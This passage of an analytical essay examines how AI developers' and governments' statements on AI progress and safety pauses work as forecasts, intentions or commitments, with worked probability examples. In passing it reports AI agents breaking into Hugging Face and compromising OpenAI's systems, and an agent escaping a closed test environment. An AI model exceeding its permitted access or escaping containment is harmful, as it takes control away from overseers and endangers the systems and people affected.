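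Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in 2026. The change of leader didn't obviously cancel the pledge, which was the party's, but it did change who was deliberating. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the new government's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said at the Labour Party's conference in September that he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer Breese quotes thought Narayan was overstating the law.

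In October, though, the government tabled a clause in its cyber security bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Someone who had forecast "no AI bill" would have been right, but might still have been surprised that ministers sought binding powers over AI companies through another bill.

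On 30 November Burnham indicated to a committee of MPs that common international principles should come before further national legislation. This puts the two in order without predicting that the legislation will ever happen. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the government has set no timetable for a bill. A week after Burnham spoke, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that testing models before release shouldn't become a legal duty, and that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it legislated (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026). The second claim is a conditional forecast about AI companies, which he used as a reason against the bill. It gives no probability for the bill, but an onlooker who hears it should probably lower her estimate.

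### The Manchester Compact

Burnham's statement of 30 November, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), makes several kinds of commitment. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" to keep AI under human control.

| Wording | What kind of statement it is | When outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|
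| "has committed to put AI at the top of the agenda" | A commitment, which the chair can largely keep alone | During 2027 |
| "with the aim of agreeing" a Compact | An intention, which depends on other countries | At the summit in November 2027 |
| The AI Security Institute "will publish" details of new standards | A commitment with a deadline | Before the G20 meeting in Miami |
| The government "will pass" the cyber security bill | A commitment, combined with a prediction about Parliament | When Parliament has finished with the bill |
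| It "will table an amendment" that "will commit to a review" | A commitment to make another commitment | When the amendment appears |

The most important item rightly has the weakest verb. Britain can't bring about an agreement among the G20 just by choosing to, so the Compact isn't an option in Levi's sense, and "We will agree a Compact" would have been either a boast or a forecast. The government could have given a forecast, since even on the strong thesis a country may put odds on what other countries will do, given its own best efforts. It would be useful to know whether officials think the chance is 10% or 60%, because that affects how long to wait for the Compact before passing a national law. But a low figure might discourage the other countries, which is a reason of MacKay's sort for not publishing it.

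A week later, none of the items with deadlines were due yet. The statement contains no commitment to introduce an AI bill.

### The dates in the EU's AI Act

The European Union already had a law, the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. Under its timetable, most of the remaining rules "shall apply from 2 August 2026", including those for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants. The rules for high-risk AI built into products like medical devices were to apply from August 2027. "Shall" here imposes duties on companies from a set date, rather than predicting something or expressing an intention. It also gives the people protected by the rules something to rely on, although the legislature can still change the date.

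In the summer of 2025 European companies asked for a delay, partly because the technical standards they needed weren't ready. A spokesman for the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, replied in July that there was no grace period and "no pause". In November the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until the standards were available, or at the latest until December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for products. In May 2026, less than three months before the original date, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules to those two dates.

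The spokesman's statement was literally true, because he used the present tense and there was no pause in July. But companies had asked about the future, and many probably heard either a forecast that the date would hold or a promise to defend it. It was a poor forecast, since the standards were already widely known to be missing, and if it was a promise, the Commission broke it within five months. The literal reading avoids both problems, but it didn't help a company decide whether to hire compliance staff that autumn.

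Such a company could have used the CBO's method, planned for the law as it stood, and been ready more than a year early. Or it could have estimated the chance of a delay, as Daniel would. Suppose that getting ready by August 2026 cost 100, that spreading the work over another year would reduce this to 60, and that missing a deadline that held would cost 200 in total. If the probability of a delay is p, the expected cost of waiting is 60p + 200(1 − p), which is less than 100 when p is above about 0.71. The Commission knew more than anyone about whether it would propose a delay, but it published no estimate of p.

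## 2023 to 2026: AI developers' forecasts of their own research

AI developers give dates more readily than the European Commission did. Their executives often announce when they expect AI to reach some level of ability. These executives also decide how much to spend, which research to pursue and when to release the result, so their forecasts of AI progress are partly forecasts of their own decisions.

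In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. The plan was to begin by building an automated researcher to work on them. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Anyone estimating the plan's chances in 2023 had to consider both how hard the problems were and how long OpenAI would keep the team working on them.

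### One goal in several wordings

OpenAI set a broader goal in a livestream in October 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said "we think it is plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. In a summary he posted the next day, reproduced in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), Altman now called the dates "internal goals" and said the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. He added, "We may totally fail at this goal".

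Reporters made this sound firmer. The Information described it as a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, about what the company "expects" to have. It later wrote that Altman had said he "believed" OpenAI would have the intern by September.

"Plausible" expresses a forecast, but it could mean 20% or 70%. A goal is closer to an intention, though people can pursue a goal they expect to miss. Altman hadn't made a commitment in either case, since nobody outside the company gained a claim to an automated intern. If September had ended without one, OpenAI would have missed its goal, and the prediction that The Information reported would have been wrong. Altman could still have been right to call it "plausible", because plausible things often don't happen.

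The goal also depended on OpenAI's own actions, since it has to buy or rent hundreds of thousands of GPUs and assign them to this project rather than another. Altman called the two objectives the "core thrust of our research program", and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reported them alongside a plan to spend 1.4 trillion dollars on computing. An outsider who learned that OpenAI had dropped the spending plan would have had good reason to think it less likely to meet either date, even without learning anything new about AI.

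### Who decided that the intern had arrived

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that "according to our measurements" it had reached the first goal. By its definition, a research intern is an AI system that works "under human direction" and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, a few of which would keep a skilled person busy for several days. It didn't say how many GPUs the system was using.

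OpenAI reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent is an AI program that carries out a task over many steps, and an agent-workday is eight hours of its running time. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day. These figures measure how much OpenAI used its agents, which was largely its own choice. OpenAI also reported that the agents were succeeding more often at researchers' tasks, but another of its AI systems had graded the results, and the analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. People had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

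In November the company published a follow-up with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), and the subtitle *The jagged frontier*. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents completed a task without help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

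Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that AI agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of tasks writing complex code for running finished models. Researchers also complained about the agents' judgement. By then, the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day.

The rise from 23% to 46% is partly a result of which tasks researchers chose to delegate. As The Rundown AI notes, the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so the agents may have improved, or researchers may have learned which tasks to give them. Suppose agents always succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If researchers switch from delegating mostly hard tasks to mostly easy ones, the success rate will rise steeply even if the agents haven't changed.

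OpenAI probably met its goal by its own definition. An intern who works "under human direction" may need help, so it doesn't matter much that agents failed at most of the longer tasks when nobody stepped in. But the definition doesn't include a success rate, and it's hard to think of a result that would have forced OpenAI to announce failure. OpenAI could instead have asked whether its researchers would choose a model over a human intern. While the goal was still open, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model for most tasks, so the model had already passed that test, at least for him.

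A developer with a vague goal can move it towards what it has built, whereas a central bank can't choose its test afterwards in this way because its interest rate path consists of figures. The same problem will arise in 2028. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI aims to have a true automated AI researcher by March of that year "and define what that means". Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions. That distinguishes it from the intern, but someone will still have to judge whether the questions are any good.

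### Two dates from other companies

Some predictions, such as release dates, are easier to check. In July 2024 Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, said that its Grok 3 model would be ready at the end of the year. xAI released it in February 2025, about seven weeks late. But a developer controls its release dates about as much as anything it forecasts, because it can nearly always release something. So we can't tell from Musk's small error whether the research went slowly or xAI decided to wait for a better model.

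In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. That October he said this was true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. It was much less clearly true of programming in general. The prediction was most accurate where Amodei had the most control over the result, since Anthropic can decide how much of its code to write with AI.

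### The chance of a pause hidden in a date

Suppose a developer called Larkfield announces that it has a 60% chance of building an automated researcher by the end of 2028. Its staff also think the chance is 70% if the company presses on, but only 10% if it pauses its most advanced research for a year. They have never discussed how likely a pause is. The formula that turned Ruth's credence about her flat into an act-credence gives:

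P(press on) = (0.6 − 0.1) / (0.7 − 0.1) = 5/6

P(pause) = 1 − 5/6 = 1/6

Larkfield's announced figure therefore implies a one-in-six chance that it will pause, whether or not Larkfield intended this. The directors should have announced 70% if they say they would never pause, or 40% if they think a pause is as likely as not.

Under the strong thesis, Larkfield can't hold the 60% probability while its directors are deciding whether to pause, though it can hold the 70% and the 10%. Levi would allow the 60% if the decision about pausing won't be made until next year. Most forecasts of AI progress cover years in which a company will make many choices that it isn't yet considering, so the strong thesis would rarely rule them out. It would apply on the day the board meets to discuss a pause, when outsiders would most like to know the odds.

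An outsider who sees only the 60% can't work out the one-in-six chance of a pause, and small differences in the other figures change it considerably. If Larkfield's staff put the chance of success without a pause at 65%, the implied chance of a pause falls to about 9%. If they put the chance of success at 80%, the implied chance of a pause rises to about 29%.

Real companies also have more than two options. Suppose Larkfield would have an 80% chance if it doubled its spending, 60% if it kept spending at the present rate and 10% if it paused. It could then announce 60% in two very different situations. It might be certain that it will keep spending at the present rate, or it might think there are five chances in seven that it will double its spending and two in seven that it will pause.

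What counts as a pause also matters. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and compromised OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI responded by stopping reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Some other research resumed under tighter controls, and some stayed on hold. A month after the two weeks ended, OpenAI announced that it had met the intern goal. Someone who had put the chance of meeting the goal at 10% given *any* pause would have been badly wrong, though 10% might have been about right for a year-long pause.

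### What American law counts as forward-looking

Companies that sell shares have a legal reason to be careful with such statements, because investors who lose money may sue over a forecast that proved wrong. In 1995 Congress gave companies some protection in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act. The Act's definition of a "forward-looking statement" includes both projections of items such as revenue and capital spending and statements of "the plans and objectives of management for future operations". In Anscombe's terms, the law puts estimates of the future and expressions of intention in the same category.

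This protection, known as a safe harbour, covers a company in two main cases. The first is when the company labels the statement as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make things turn out differently. The second is when the investor can't prove that whoever made the statement actually knew it was false or misleading, even if the company gave no adequate warning. The Act doesn't require a company to update the statement later. That makes sense for an honest forecast, which was either reasonable or not when the company made it. It would be a strange rule for a promise, since a person who promises to come on Friday and then changes her mind should at least warn the other person.

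The safe harbour covers only companies that already have to file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator. OpenAI was privately owned in October 2025, so the safe harbour didn't apply to Altman's post. It also excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October, is for such an offering.

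Anthropic's forecasts in that document still had some legal protection. An older Commission rule covers projections and plans in filed documents if the company had a reasonable basis for them and made them in good faith. Courts have also held that specific warnings can keep a forecast from misleading investors. Anthropic did warn investors about AI's risks, but Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it wrote very little about the risks to everyone else.

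### Anthropic's commitments and its expectations

Anthropic amended the filing on 2 November and gave a total of $895.4 billion for its purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) gives enough detail to separate what the company has contracted to spend from what it merely expects to spend:

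| Amount | Arrangement | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| About $682 billion | Contracts and leases without the rights or conditions in the next row | Commitment |
| About $214 billion | Contracts that someone can terminate, or that start only if certain conditions are met | Commitment that may lapse |
| $150 billion to $175 billion | Likely payments under arrangements with no fixed sum | Forecast |

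The $895.4 billion excludes the last row, which is a forecast rather than a commitment. Some of that total is also uncertain, because it depends on conditions or on decisions that the parties haven't made. On 10 November Anthropic raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

These contracts are fairly good evidence of what Anthropic will do. In the November 2 version, $69.8 billion was due within a year of the end of September, slightly more than four times the company's third-quarter revenue. Some contracts require payment even if Anthropic leaves the computers idle. A company that owes this much will be reluctant to stop work, so an outsider should probably lower her estimate of the chance of a long pause.

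Anthropic's contracts for computing commit it only to paying for the computers. It could pause its most advanced research and use the computers to serve customers. OpenAI did something similar in August, when it restricted work on its Astra models because they might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week it gave 59.2% less computing to experiments with those models, but about 85% of what Astra lost went to other models. Contracts for computing are therefore a better guide to how much AI research a company will do than to which models it will work on.

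Anthropic also made a forecast about itself. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's estimates indicated that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Meeting that definition has consequences under its safety policy. "Imminently" suggests weeks or months, but "may" makes the forecast much less informative. Anthropic gave no probability. Whether its AI speeds up its research depends partly on how much of that research it chooses to hand over to the AI.

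The filing gives some of Anthropic's reasons, which readers can use to estimate how likely the company is to pause. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz concludes that the core of the business plan is to have AI improve AI, that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this, and that it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. If that reading is right, Anthropic is unlikely to pause alone, and the chance that it pauses at all depends mainly on other companies and on governments.

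### What the developer knows

Developers have a great deal of evidence that the public lacks, including tests of unreleased models and their own training plans and results. In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, see much of this evidence, including internal forecasts of how a future model would perform. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the change.

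That surprised many outsiders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration. The speed-up is also clear only when one looks at unreleased models as well as public ones. A developer's honest estimate of how fast the research is going should therefore usually count for more than an outsider's.

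The public doesn't always get that figure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". Both versions may be true, since the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but a reader of the public version would have been much more confident that the true figure was below 2 than a reader of the private one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

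METR's readers have a similar problem. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement, much as Ruth would have to trust Daniel if he told her the odds but not his reasons.

Inside knowledge can also be unreliable, because working at a company doesn't make someone good at estimating how much AI has sped up her work. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey, and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, and METR's previous research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

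### Whose forecast to use

The developer has less of an advantage in forecasting its own decisions. It knows which way its directors are leaning, but its investors, staff and rivals will react to whatever it publishes. A company that announced a one-in-six chance of pausing might lose some of its researchers to a company that didn't. An outsider has less to lose by giving an honest estimate. The psychologists' experiments also suggest that people who know only a little about someone can predict what she will do nearly as well as she can, though nobody has shown that this holds for companies.

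Some outside forecasters avoid the question. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's internal figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's measure, Claude led under 1% of its AI research and development work in February 2026 and 26% in August. That period contained no long pause, and extending the trend assumes that there won't be one, so Todd's projection is best read as a forecast of what happens if Anthropic continues without a long pause.

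A government deciding whether to require a pause needs conditional forecasts like these. From Larkfield's 70% and 10%, it can estimate how much a year's pause would probably delay the automated researcher. The 60% is much less useful because it already includes Larkfield's guess about whether the government will act. Officials who relied on it would be using a forecast of their own decision to help them make that decision. However, nobody can check a conditional forecast whose condition never comes true. If Larkfield continues without a pause, its 10% will never be tested, and a company that dislikes pauses has a motive to exaggerate the delay one would cause.

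Outsiders can also combine the two kinds of knowledge. Suppose someone trusts Larkfield's staff about the research but thinks, from the company's record and the mood in parliament, that there is a 40% chance of a pause. Her own forecast for the end of 2028 is then:

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46

She disagrees with Larkfield's 60% without disputing any of its beliefs about AI. To do this, she needs the two conditional figures, which companies that announce dates rarely publish.

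## 2023 to 2026: AI developers' safety pledges as forecasts, intentions and commitments

A developer that doesn't publish the odds of a pause may still have promised to pause in certain circumstances. Outsiders can use that promise in their forecasts if they can tell what the developer promised and the developer can't cancel it as soon as keeping it becomes expensive. Four pledges made since 2023 differ considerably on both points.

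### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a team for aligning superintelligence, which means making AI much smarter than people do what people intend. It also pledged computing power: "We are dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date." OpenAI was to use this computing power for alignment over four years.

OpenAI called solving the problem in four years a "goal" and warned that it might not succeed. It attached no warning or condition to its pledge of computing power, which it already had and could assign as it liked. It also named nobody who could release it from the pledge. The announcement also advertised jobs, so the researchers who joined because of it probably had the best claim to have the pledge kept. By the Restatement's test, they seem justified in having understood the pledge as a commitment.

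They apparently didn't get the computing power they expected. Fortune (2024) reported that, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, OpenAI never allocated it in the ten months before disbanding the team.

If OpenAI pledged the computing power to the team, it broke the pledge within a year. It could reply that its wording pledged the power to the problem, not the team, and that it said it expected many teams to contribute. The four years also don't end until July 2027. The amount is a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, so if its total has since grown tenfold, the pledge now comes to 2% of it. On this reading OpenAI could still keep its word fairly easily, but an outsider could check only by knowing how much computing power it had in 2023 and how much of that has gone to alignment since.

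### Promising Y if X happens

The other pledges have conditions. Suppose Ruth tells the manager, "If the trains are running on Friday, I will be there." She is bound from the moment she says it, though she has said nothing about how likely the trains are to run. She and the manager can both put odds on that, and the strong thesis doesn't object, because running the trains isn't one of her options. If he thinks there is an 80% chance of trains, and a 90% chance that she will keep her word if they run, he can expect her with a probability of:

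0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

Her promise affects only the 90%. She breaks it only if the trains run and she stays away, so if there is a strike, he learns nothing about how reliable she is.

AI developers make promises of the form "if a model becomes dangerous before our safeguards are ready, we will pause". Unlike Ruth, the developer partly controls whether the condition is met, because it decides how fast to train stronger models, how much to spend on safeguards, and which tests show that a model is dangerous. It can keep its word without pausing by finishing the safeguards in time, which is what such a promise should encourage. But it can also do so by choosing tests that its models won't fail. Under the strong thesis, a developer that is still deciding how much to spend on safeguards has no probability that the condition will be met, though outsiders can have one.

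### Anthropic's policy and its revisions

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described this as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards, and the 2025 version repeated the description.

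The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists what the company changed each time. The table picks out the changes that bear most on a pause:

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Anthropic will pause if safeguards aren't ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided now leads to more testing, not automatically to stronger safeguards |
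| 2.1 | March 2025 | Anthropic need no longer define the tests for each level of danger one level ahead |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | The stricter security standard need not stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Whether Anthropic must delay now depends on its rivals |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Anthropic spells out that it may pause even when it doesn't have to |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | An oversight trust can ask for outside review of risk reports |
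| 3.3 | May 2026 | Anthropic redraws the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | AI that speeds up research doesn't cross the research threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing |

The promise to pause stayed in place until 2026. But a developer can leave such a promise unchanged and still make a pause less likely by changing what counts as dangerous or as an adequate safeguard. Some of these changes were probably improvements. For instance, Anthropic argued that the self-copying abilities it had first worried about didn't call for the stronger safeguards.

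Anthropic's record under the early versions of its policy is fairly good. It introduced the stronger safeguards that the policy called level 3, and still promises to maintain them. In its public log of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted several small lapses in the first year. For example, it ran one round of tests three days late under a rule that required them every three months. Anthropic, which sets its own deadlines, then changed the interval to six months. It said the shorter interval led to rushed work, which may well be true.

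On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote in the same log that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. The timing shows that a developer may be rewriting its conditions at about the time they start to matter. It doesn't show that Anthropic was escaping a pause, since that threshold required a written case about the risks, and the company published a report of that kind anyway.

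The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It promises to delay only in certain situations, which arise once it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model. Roughly, this means a model that could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or that has helped to double the pace of AI progress.

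| Situation | Must Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Yes, until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case for safety | Yes, until its own precautions are at least as good |
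| A rival has such a model, or is close to one, and can't make a strong case for safety | No |

Anthropic adds that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and that it will then use its best judgement. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

The last row describes a close race with at least one careless competitor. Many people most wanted the old promise to hold in that situation, because they had understood it as a binding commitment, like Odyssean guidance. The question may soon be practical, because Anthropic has told investors that it may be about to meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress.

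### The right to revise

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to hold the company to its public mission. No user, government or other outsider can veto the changes.

Suppose Ruth says, "I promise to come on Friday, and I may cancel this promise whenever I like." The manager knows what she intends but can't hold her to it, because she can cancel on Thursday without breaking her word. An unlimited right to revise a commitment turns it into a statement of present intention, because the person who made it can decide alone whether she is still bound.

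Anthropic's right to change its policy has some limits. The current version applies until the company has gone through its procedure, and Anthropic has promised to publish each new version and record the changes. It has therefore committed itself not to change its mind secretly, which has some value because staff, customers and journalists can object. But it need only publish a new version by the day it takes effect. If Ruth promises to come unless she cancels by Wednesday, and she hasn't cancelled, then on Thursday the manager can safely clear the team's afternoon. Anthropic's policy sets no such deadline for changes. The company can also change its promise to publish them, since that promise is part of the same policy.

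For a forecaster, the right adds a term to the earlier calculation. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a developer's models become dangerous before its safeguards are ready, and an 80% chance that it would then keep a promise to pause that was still in force. If there is a 90% chance that the promise will still be in force when it's needed, the chance of a pause under the policy is:

0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.216

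A promise to pause places no burden on a developer until it is close to having to pause, and that is when it has most reason to revise its policy. The 90% might be reasonable if developers revised their policies at random times instead. If the chance that the promise survives until a pause is close is only 40%, the result falls to just under 10%.

Anthropic gives two main reasons for keeping the right to change its policy. The first is that nobody in 2023 knew how to test the models of 2026, so a fixed policy would have tied the company to bad tests. It has also found that listing the required safeguards in advance is "overly rigid". The second reason, which it gives for the 2026 rewrite, is that if a careful developer stopped while careless ones carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

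The first reason is a good reason to let a developer correct its tests, but not to let it decide alone whether to drop the promise to pause. A promise can be flexible if someone else has to agree to the changes, as when the manager lets Ruth come on Monday instead. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the voluntary commitment that AI companies made at Seoul in 2024, but Tech Monitor quotes him as adding that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". GovAI notes that company policies like Anthropic's have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Legislatures can amend their laws, as the EU did with its dates, but developers can't. Anthropic agrees in principle, writing that outside bodies should ideally decide whether a developer's case for safety is adequate.

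Anthropic's reason about rivals depends on a forecast. The company wrote that the situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. It therefore weakened its promise before knowing whether keeping that promise would do the harm it feared. That could be prudent, since a company that waits until a rival is about to overtake it will seem to be making excuses. But the people who had relied on the promise, including some who took jobs because of it, had no say in whether the forecast was good enough.

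### The commitments made at Seoul

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 AI companies had signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* at a summit in Seoul. According to Longterm Wiki, each company agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds for "intolerable" risks, and not to develop or deploy models that exceeded them. The promise not to develop such models is conditional, as in Anthropic's policy. Each company sets its own thresholds, so it can make its promise easier to keep by setting a high threshold, even though it can't rewrite the joint text.

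Anthropic signed the Seoul text, but its 2026 policy is hard to reconcile with it. The text makes no exception for a close race with careless rivals. Anthropic might reply that a risk is tolerable if refusing to take it would leave the world in more danger. But if "intolerable" depends on what other companies are doing, outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept its word from its models alone.

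The British government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had signed by February 2025, but it gives no count of how many have complied. Counting the published frameworks could overstate compliance, because publishing a framework is easier than keeping the promise not to develop dangerous models. Checking that promise would require examining models that the companies haven't released.

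An earlier pledge suggests what such a check might find. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, four leading developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access. The British technology department told the magazine that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" when asked whether voluntary commitments were enough.

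### What Altman and Brockman would rather do

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a statement about superintelligence. They wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future in the process (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They added, "This is a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make."

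The words "would rather" in the first sentence express a preference between two outcomes. The sentence isn't a prediction, because it contains no claim about what OpenAI will do or how likely anything is. It doesn't express a decision either, since people can prefer one outcome to another without forming any plan. Ruth would rather stay in her present job than take the new one at half the pay, but she hasn't decided anything by saying so, because nobody has offered her the new job at that pay.

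The preference also compares two certainties, whereas OpenAI will actually have to choose under uncertainty. Suppose it values never building superintelligence at 0, building it and keeping control at 50, and building it and losing control at −100. It would then rather never build than lose control, exactly as Altman and Brockman say. But if the risk of losing control is 20%, building is worth:

0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20

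So OpenAI should build, and with these values it should do so at any risk below one in three. People who would never accept a risk of that size could sincerely sign the same sentence. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman had set a much stricter standard in September, when he told the Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk is acceptable.

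The second sentence calls the first a commitment, and readers can fairly treat it as one. The natural way to state the preference as a commitment is "if building superintelligence would surrender human control, we will not build it". OpenAI would break this promise only if it built superintelligence when doing so would surrender human control, and Altman and Brockman don't say who decides whether it would. As Constantin points out, they also don't say where the first limit on AI's abilities should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. They do suggest that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models are doing.

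In a post quoted by Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Altman wrote that the limits "can increase over time" as safety measures and human abilities improve. OpenAI's statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The education writer Stephen Downes concluded that the statement was a fancy way of saying that there are no limits (Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*). That is a little unfair, because a limit that rises only when safeguards improve is still a limit, provided that someone other than the company judges the safeguards.

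In OpenAI's favour, the company also reports that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, "at a real competitive cost". The pause is better evidence of how OpenAI might act than the sentence about what it would rather do. For now, that sentence is best read as a sincere-sounding preference and an invitation to other companies to make a joint commitment. It would become OpenAI's own commitment if the company named a limit and let someone else enforce it.

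Anthropic made some smaller but more definite pledges on the same day. It had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve security and alignment. It also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it wouldn't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is absurdly short, and it is much less than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. But someone with access to the company's records could check whether Anthropic kept the promise. Anthropic adopted the waiting period "as an experiment", which leaves it free to revise the pledge.

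### "Others will build it if we do not"

Developers usually say that competition with one another makes them reluctant to promise more. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks a company that slows down alone risks handing control of the technology to whoever doesn't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei worries mainly that authoritarian governments may control AI if careful companies don't build it. Nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asks the US government to help develop ways to slow everyone.

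At its best, the argument is ordinary decision theory. A developer reasons that if it stops, its rivals will continue, and that because they are less careful, the result will be worse than if it had continued too. The first step is a conditional forecast about other people, which even the strong thesis allows. That forecast may be true, and a developer would be irresponsible to ignore it.

"It will be built anyway" sounds like the same forecast but may not be. Suppose the directors of Larkfield say that stopping would be pointless, because there is a 95% chance that someone will build superintelligence. They are 90% sure that Larkfield itself will press on, and in that case they think someone is certain to succeed. If Larkfield stopped, they would put the chance at only 50%:

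0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

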